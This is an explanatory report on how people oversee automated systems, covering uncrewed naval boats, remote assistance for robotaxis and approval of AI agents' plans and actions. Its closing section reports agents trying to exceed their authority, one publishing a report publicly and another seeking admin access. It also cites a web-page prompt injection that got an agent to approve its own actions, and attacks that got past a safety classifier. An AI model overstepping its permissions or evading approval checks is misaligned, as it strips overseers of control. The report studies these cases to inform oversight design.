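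Two other experts, who judged the mixture with a new interface, also preferred different degrees of automation at different stages. Van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that a mixture best reflects operational, regulatory and technical realities, but say they have not yet fully evaluated its claimed benefits.

Four experts can help a design a lot at this stage because they know what a commander will refuse to delegate, which rules a navy has to follow and what information is missing from a screen. If all four had objected to automatic manoeuvres, it would have been foolish to continue without finding out why. But experts can't reliably tell from a scenario how fast tired operators would respond or how many of the machine's mistakes they would catch. In RoboFlag, the arrangement that gave the best results also felt like slightly more work, so a study based only on opinions might have ranked it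 lower.

The ranked list of actions could please experts and still lead operators into errors when the ranking is wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. Some got a plain list of possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others got a ranked list, the top three choices or a single recommendation. Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. But when the machine was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation, though not with the plain list. The effect was especially strong when the machine was right 80% of the time, probably because people had learned to trust it. The explanations in the naval design might protect operators against this, and an experiment with some deliberately wrong rankings would test whether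 they do.

Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely too much on the system, and that operators may be confused about who is in control when some actions need approval and others don't. As a partial remedy, a crew could decide before a mission which actions need approval, and lock critical tasks so that they can't become automatic during it.

Even with a locked task, an operator who was busy with another boat could "approve" an escalation by not answering. The general description of the mixture requires human approval for critical actions, but the more detailed design also lets the system go ahead when a visible countdown runs out. A boat that faces an acute threat may have no default as harmless as SAS123's left turn, because waiting could be as dangerous as acting. The navy would have to decide in advance, for each type of action, whether it would rather risk acting without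 approval or waiting too long.

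## Remote help for driverless cars

A driverless car that needs help can usually stop and wait safely for an answer, which an uncrewed boat facing a threat may be unable to do. The car's software can then send a question to a person in an office, perhaps in another state. The industry calls this remote assistance if the person gives information or advice and the software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link.

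### What each kind of help leaves to the car

A remote person can confirm what the car is looking at, choose between plans that its software proposes, draw a path for it, or steer and brake. A model of ordinary driving helps to show how these differ. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, treat the driver and the car as one system with four control loops:

- Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, mostly before departure.
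- Monitoring follows traffic, hazards, signs and the state of the car for much of the journey, and produces plans.
- Regulating turns a plan into a target speed and a position relative to other traffic, over anything from a second to a minute.
- Tracking makes the small corrections that hold that speed and position, each in less than a second.

In earlier models, control happens at one level at a time and switches between levels. Hollnagel and colleagues objected that a driver can stay in lane, overtake and think about fuel all at once. A computer driver can also work at several levels at once, so a remote operator can intervene at one level while the software handles the others.

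| Help | Example | Loop the person enters | What the car still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm what the car is looking at | Is this school bus showing its stop signals? | Monitoring, with a single fact | Makes the plan and carries it out |
| Choose between plans | Wait for the queue to clear, or change lanes twice to pass it | Monitoring, at the point where a plan comes out | Chooses its exact position, speed and timing, and steers |
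| Draw a path | Around a truck that blocks a narrow street | Regulating | Chooses when to go and how fast, and steers |
| Steer and brake | Move a stranded car out of a traffic lane | Tracking | Enforces a speed limit and checks the connection |

The placement is a matter of judgement because the model describes human drivers in partly automated cars. The first row is also hard to place on the six levels of cognitive control. Reading the lights on a bus is at the physical level, but the answer determines the kind of situation, which is the frame.

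Most companies say they do not give remote staff the level of control in the last row. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice, and that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's letter describes a car that stops and proposes a plan, which the agent can approve or replace with another.

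### Delay and the remote driver

Remote driving depends heavily on how quickly pictures and commands travel. At 50 km/h, a car covers 50,000 / 3,600, or about 13.9 metres, every second. If the video takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, then by the time the remote driver sees a scene the car has moved on by

13.9 × 0.2 ≈ 2.8 metres

A pedestrian who steps into the road is therefore 2.8 metres closer to the car than the screen shows. The command to brake also takes time to reach the car. Motional's staff don't steer, but its link takes about 300 milliseconds from car to person and 80 milliseconds back. For a remote driver, such a link would add 380 milliseconds to the normal reaction time, during which the car would travel another 5.3 metres.

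Delay is most serious in the tracking loop, where a correction takes less than a second. If a steering command arrives 380 milliseconds late, the drift it was meant to correct has already grown, so the driver may steer too far and then have to correct again. Slowing down helps a great deal, because at 10 mph the car travels only 0.9 metres in 200 milliseconds.

A remote operator who draws a path for a car can be several seconds late without much danger if the car checks the path before using it. In its letter to Markey, the driverless taxi company Waymo describes one of its cars receiving a suggested route, detecting a cyclist about to enter it, and waiting until the road was clear.

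*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. It still treats the longer delay for Waymo's staff in the Philippines (250 milliseconds, against 150 for US staff) as a serious risk. That would be a strong objection if they steered the cars, but when a question takes a person several seconds to read and answer, another tenth of a second makes little difference. A lost connection or a long queue is a bigger worry.

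Accuracy is another reason, besides delay, to leave the steering to the machine. In Dorneich and colleagues' simulated landings, non-pilots landed much closer to the target, with only slightly more wrong decisions, when the automation steered and they only decided whether to land. That study was small and concerned aircraft, so it can't settle how to rescue a car. A test with cars would need to vary the delay and record how long each rescue takes, because a remote driver might be clumsier than the car's software but still clear a junction sooner.

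### What Waymo's staff see, and what Tesla's can do

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), remote staff can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, see a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and rewind to see what just happened. The car and staff communicate mostly through questions and answers. For example, at a construction site with oddly placed cones, the car may ask which lane the cones close. Staff can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

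Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. They can cover so many because they don't watch the cars. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and returns to a pool to wait for the next. About half the agents work in the Philippines. A more senior team in the US handles emergencies such as collisions. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the side of the road.

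One tool doesn't quite fit the description "advice, not control", because using it is very close to driving. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can make it creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. Agents may have few chances to use it for now, because Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving that November, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

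Tesla goes further, saying in its letter that staff may drive its taxis directly, but only when every other kind of help has failed. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph. Staff can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, or change its destination. Changing the destination sets a goal and leaves every loop below it to the car.

Tesla argues that with direct control, a stranded car doesn't have to wait for a field crew or the fire brigade. This is an advantage when the car's software can't find an acceptable route out, because more advice won't help. But each remote driver can move only one car at a time, so clearing dozens of cars this way would be slow.

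### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

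All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that, and it does, though perhaps only for answers to the software's own questions. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist, but these answers are much harder to check because the software requests them when its own assessment is uncertain. In the Driver-in-Control model, the Austin error was a false fact that entered the monitoring loop, and the loops below it then carried out the wrong plan smoothly.

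The agent's answer decided whether the car obeyed the law, even though confirming a fact seems like the most modest kind of help because the person never controls the path or the speed. The wording of the question may have hidden this. If the question had been "May I drive past this bus?", the agent would have known what a mistake would lead to. Zoox, another taxi company, says in its letter that its staff can see what the car intends to do, which could serve the same purpose.

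The senator's office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence or was looking at a delayed image. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems the most likely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan and a normal delay of 150 milliseconds hardly matters when a bus has been standing at the kerb for several seconds. The agent may have misread the scene, but the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

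### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some requested confirmation first, which led to a backlog of requests.

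Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities commission, gives more detail:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the recall |

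Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of heavy traffic or other drivers rather than dark signals. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since it is nearly twice the number of cars. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand fits Waymo's figures well.

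The authority also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports a wait of 53 minutes in at least one case.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause such a backlog. Suppose ten agents are free to deal with dark signals and each answer takes 20 seconds, so that together they give 30 answers a minute. At 25 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 36, the queue grows by six cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will stand at its junction for four minutes. (These figures are invented.)

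The cars asked whether it was safe and appropriate to go through a particular intersection. They already planned to treat it as a four-way stop and needed approval to proceed, but they lacked the wider context, which was that the power was out across the district. Anyone who knew this could have answered hundreds of these requests at once, but the agents had to answer them one car at a time.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that its software resolves most requests before an agent replies. But at the dark signals, according to the filing, cars that had asked for help waited for the reply, so it was more than advice. Stopping is a safe default for one uncertain car on a quiet street, but a poor one for many cars at busy junctions. Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order.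 Remote staff who deal with each car separately may find this difficult.

Waymo has since changed the level at which people help. It can now mark a whole region as having a power outage, which gives every car there the context it lacked and should reduce requests for help. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals also triggers an internal alert so that managers can react sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

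Marking the region is a sensible correction, but a wrong mark on the map could mislead every car in the district, whereas a wrong answer about one junction misleads only one car. Police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, where it would have been wrong for a car to follow the four-way-stop rule. The cars still have to recognise such exceptions, and some will presumably still need to request help.

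Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the staffing and the slow reaction, but the rule that sent each car to a person for confirmation was part of the design. Waymo says the rule dates from the early days of the service, when the fleet was smaller.

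### What the rules require, and what outsiders can check

On 28 April 2026, California approved new rules for driverless vehicles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the department's most comprehensive yet. According to The Robot Report, they set licensing, permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must also report when a vehicle becomes immobilised and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* adds that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, a rule that Waymo would have broken badly during the power cut.

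The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance and has announced a bill on where remote staff may work, their qualifications, delay and reporting. There is at least one partial exception to the lack of standards, as Zoox says it runs its taxis under an exemption from the federal road safety regulator that expressly allows remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements.

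Much of what the public knows about remote help still comes from the companies themselves:

| Claim | Source | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's staff give advice and don't drive | Waymo | An audit by the certification firm TÜV SÜD in 2025, as Waymo describes it |
| The cars ignore dangerous advice | All seven companies | The NTSB's school bus case is a counterexample |
| Cars resolve most requests before a person answers | Waymo | None in these documents |
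| Delays of 150 and 250 milliseconds | Waymo | None in these documents |
| Marking a blackout will prevent another backlog | Waymo | None in these documents |

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo argued that the number would reveal trade secrets and isn't material to understanding how well its system performs. The number matters for staffing, though, because a company that knows how often its cars ask for help on a normal day can estimate how many more requests its agents could handle in a blackout. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That suggests its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles, but the percentages don't show how often the cars ask for help.

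## Approving the plans or the single steps of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task. Like a driverless car, it can stop and ask a person for help. The question may be about the whole plan or a single click, and it usually goes to the user, who may be busy with something else. Researchers and companies have begun to measure which of these questions people answer carefully.

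### From a request to a click

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and its settings, such as a hotel search with a city and two dates. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

Some agents write a plan before they act. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Microsoft Research that shows the user a list of steps in plain language and starts only when the user accepts it. A part of the program called the orchestrator then checks repeatedly whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If there is more to do, it sends an instruction to a component that browses the web, writes code or handles files. That component may take several actions to finish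 one step. If the plan has stopped working, the orchestrator writes a new one and shows it to the user for approval.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Amsterdam for a conference, from 10 to 12 March, for at most £450. The user can step in at five points:

| Where the user steps in | In this example | Level of cognitive control |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Be in Amsterdam for the conference | Goals |
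| Setting limits | Spend at most £450, even if that means an early flight | Values |
| Editing the plan | Look up hotels before paying for the flight | Plans |
| Approving an action | Check the dates and the price before the agent pays for the hotel | Implementation |
| Watching a log | Follow each page and click, and interrupt if something looks wrong | Mostly physical |

The agent proposes to find and buy the cheapest return flight, then find and pay for a hotel. The flight costs £170 and is non-refundable. If hotels cost £150 a night that week, the trip will come to 170 + 2 × 150 = £470, which is over budget, and the user will already have bought the ticket. Anyone who reads the plan can see this risk before the agent spends anything. A user who only approves single actions may miss it, because £170 is a reasonable price for the flight.

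Now suppose the user has corrected the order, and the agent finds a hotel at £120 a night. Two nights would bring the total to £410. But on the booking form the agent enters 13 March as the departure date, which makes three nights and a total of 170 + 3 × 120 = £530. The step in the plan, "book the hotel for the conference", is still correct. The mistake is visible only in the form, so the user has to check that action or find out from the bill.

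### What 248 people caught

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave people tasks with both kinds of mistake. They recruited 347 participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the results of 248. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulation. The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

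About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan by changing, adding, deleting or splitting steps. About half could control the execution by accepting each action the agent proposed, giving feedback on it or specifying a different one. Combining the two gave four groups, and the table shows how often the task ended correctly in each.

| Task | No involvement | Plan only | Execution only | Both |
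|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, often flawed execution) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Splitting the step fixed the problem, and a tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but few participants who could edit the plan got the right result. Those who controlled only the execution couldn't add a step, so they all failed. In the trip task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some participants who controlled the execution rejected it.

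Editing also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% when people could change the plan but not the execution. The overall averages in the bottom row do not differ significantly. He and colleagues conclude that involving users in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. Their results give this some support, but involving users in execution clearly improved the outcome only in the trip task.

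A good plan also did not guarantee a good result. The agent still failed in almost a third of the cases where the plan had the highest rating (235 of 717). In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but gave it a wrong setting, like the wrong date on the hotel form.

He and colleagues expected that people who were involved would judge better when to trust the agent. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan and each execution to give a correct outcome, and compared the answers with the quality of the plan and the actual result. Involvement made no overall difference to how well participants' trust matched these. In the three tasks with flawed plans, most people in every group trusted the plan. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked.

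The measure exaggerates this problem somewhat, because it counts trust as mistaken whenever a plan falls short of the top rating. The credit card plan had a middling rating, but the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help from users. Many people who trusted that plan were therefore right about the outcome. The currency plan is a better example of misplaced trust, since it always failed unless someone changed it.

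People who were involved also reported more mental effort and less confidence. That might be acceptable for a real trip, but participants earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result, so they had little reason to look closely. The agent's model was also weak by current standards. Newer agents probably make fewer such mistakes, so the percentages are not a forecast for them.

The experiment also didn't let anyone return to the plan once execution had begun, which is a stricter separation than a practical system needs. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, so that users can see what an edit would change. In the currency task, showing one predicted action beside the two requested transactions would have made the mistake much easier to spot.

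### Microsoft's agent with several ways to step in

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent, lets users move between the plan and the actions. Users can edit the plan, pause the agent, take over its browser and hand back control. They can also save a plan for reuse and run several tasks at once.

Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. A click is harder to classify because it can sort a list of hotels or pay for a room. The program passes possibly irreversible actions to a separate language model, which judges whether to ask the user. CODA's assistant for air traffic controllers has a similar difficulty with speed changes.

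Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent with language models that simulated users by commenting on its plans and answering its requests for help. On 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations, the agent alone got 30.3% right. With a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, it got 51.9% right. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions.

This suggests that a little information at the right moment can help a lot. But in 18% of the tasks, the agent had no final answer and the simulated user supplied one, so part of the gain came from a second attempt at the question rather than from guidance. Simulated users also never get bored or distracted, which is the main worry with real users.

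Twelve people then used the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Participants often edited the plans, usually to add preferences that the agent couldn't have known. They wanted to approve payments, but several thought adding an item to a shopping basket didn't need approval. Some also wanted to be able to change an action, rather than only approve or block it.

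People who watched the agent did not always correct it. One participant noticed that it was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website but decided to trust the result anyway. Others looked away and then found it hard to work out what had happened.

Mozannar and colleagues also found that the agent often did more in a step than the step's description covered. A user who accepts "find a hotel near the conference" may therefore have accepted actions that aren't in the plan. Longer descriptions would reduce this problem, but participants already found the plans wordy. The researchers didn't measure whether the system saves people time. Only 41.7% of participants said they would like to use it frequently.

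### How often users approve without looking

Companies that run agents can observe far more users than a laboratory can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who have completed around 750 sessions, the share is over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary.

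That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Users who approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start. A higher interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. According to Claude's own classification of the interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

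According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

People who reject plans aren't necessarily good at finding errors in them. They may prefer another approach, much as the participants in Microsoft's study added their preferences. Most people in He and colleagues' study trusted the flawed plans. Approving 97% of actions doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%.

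Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

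The decline over a session is strong evidence that repeated requests make people less attentive. The overall rate is harder to apply to ordinary work, because the testers were not using their own code and had little to lose. The experiment also didn't include a dangerous plan, so it can't show whether people would have noticed such a plan more often. Anthropic published the result while arguing for a change to its own product, which is another reason to repeat the experiment independently.

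The automated check became the default for new sessions on most subscriptions on 14 August 2026. The February figures date from when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Under the new default, the agent asks a person only in certain cases, such as after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves.

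In the travel example, a classifier of this kind could probably stop an agent from sending the user's passport scan to an unknown website. It would be less likely to flag the extra hotel night, because booking three nights is normal. Only a comparison with the user's dates shows that the booking is wrong.

### Five roles for the user

To illustrate its five user roles, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, follows one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, through all of them:

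| Role | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and decides what to read | Suggests searches and summarises on request |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan, does some of the tasks, can take over any of them | Does the remaining tasks |
| Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings | Plans, carries out the work and asks for advice |
| Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms important choices | Does the rest without asking |
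| Observer | Watches a log and can switch the agent off | Does everything |

The essay mainly argues that designers choose how much autonomy an agent has. A very capable agent can still ask for approval before each action, and a simple one can run alone if its task is narrow. The argument gives companies a reason to justify how independent they make an agent, instead of treating independence as a side effect of better models.

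An approver can make decisions at different levels. The approver in the essay decides whether to supply a password for an analysis tool, which affects one action, and whether the report should be a casual list of bullet points, which affects what the whole report is for. In the travel example, one approver might confirm the £450 budget and another might confirm every click on the booking site. Only the second has a chance of seeing the wrong date, and may have stopped reading by the time it appears.

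The approver in the example can also see the agent's plan but can't comment on it, whereas the consultant can do both. A role's description should therefore cover what the user can see and what they can set at each level.

The essay proposes that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Two agents could receive the same "approver" certificate even though one asks before it spends money and the other asks only for passwords. A certificate would be more informative if it listed the decisions that require approval. Users can specify such decisions in advance under the essay's scheme, but the essay leaves open how an agent can reliably recognise others that require approval.

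### Limits that the agent can't approve for itself

A user who delegates a goal doesn't know every action the agent will take, so the agent needs limits on its authority as well as a goal. Limits on a play serve a similar purpose for drones. Where the limit is set matters a great deal with a language model, because the model may misread or lose track of "Spend at most £450" in the request. A payment card with £450 on it caps spending whatever the model writes. After the £170 flight, £280 would be left, and the bank would decline a £360 charge for three nights.

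The card wouldn't stop the agent from booking the right number of nights in the wrong week. This kind of restriction limits the damage from a mistake, but the user still has to check the dates.

Anthropic describes internal cases in which agents with legitimate tasks tried to exceed their authority. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public website. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked both attempts. A plan that read "share the report" or "set up billing access" would have looked harmless.

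Anthropic's classifier also let through 7% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it, even after Anthropic had improved it with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Firmer limits remove the agent's means of doing harm. For example, Magentic-UI runs the agent in isolated containers, with a browser that holds none of the user's saved passwords.

Requiring approval is of little use if the agent can give it. When Mozannar and colleagues deliberately switched off an agent's protections, instructions hidden in a web page got the agent to log in to its own control screen and approve its own actions. With the protections on, none of their 24 test attacks worked.

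According to Rai (2026), OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests in which the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring but probably not an ordinary travel-booking agent. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The requirement was postponed in 2026 and will now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

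Like the certification rule for cockpits, Article 14 doesn't specify the level at which people should exercise this oversight. A company could ask a recruiter to confirm every rejection a hiring agent proposes, or to approve the agent's criteria before it starts. A recruiter who confirms each rejection can overrule any of them, but may stop reading the applications after fifty or so.
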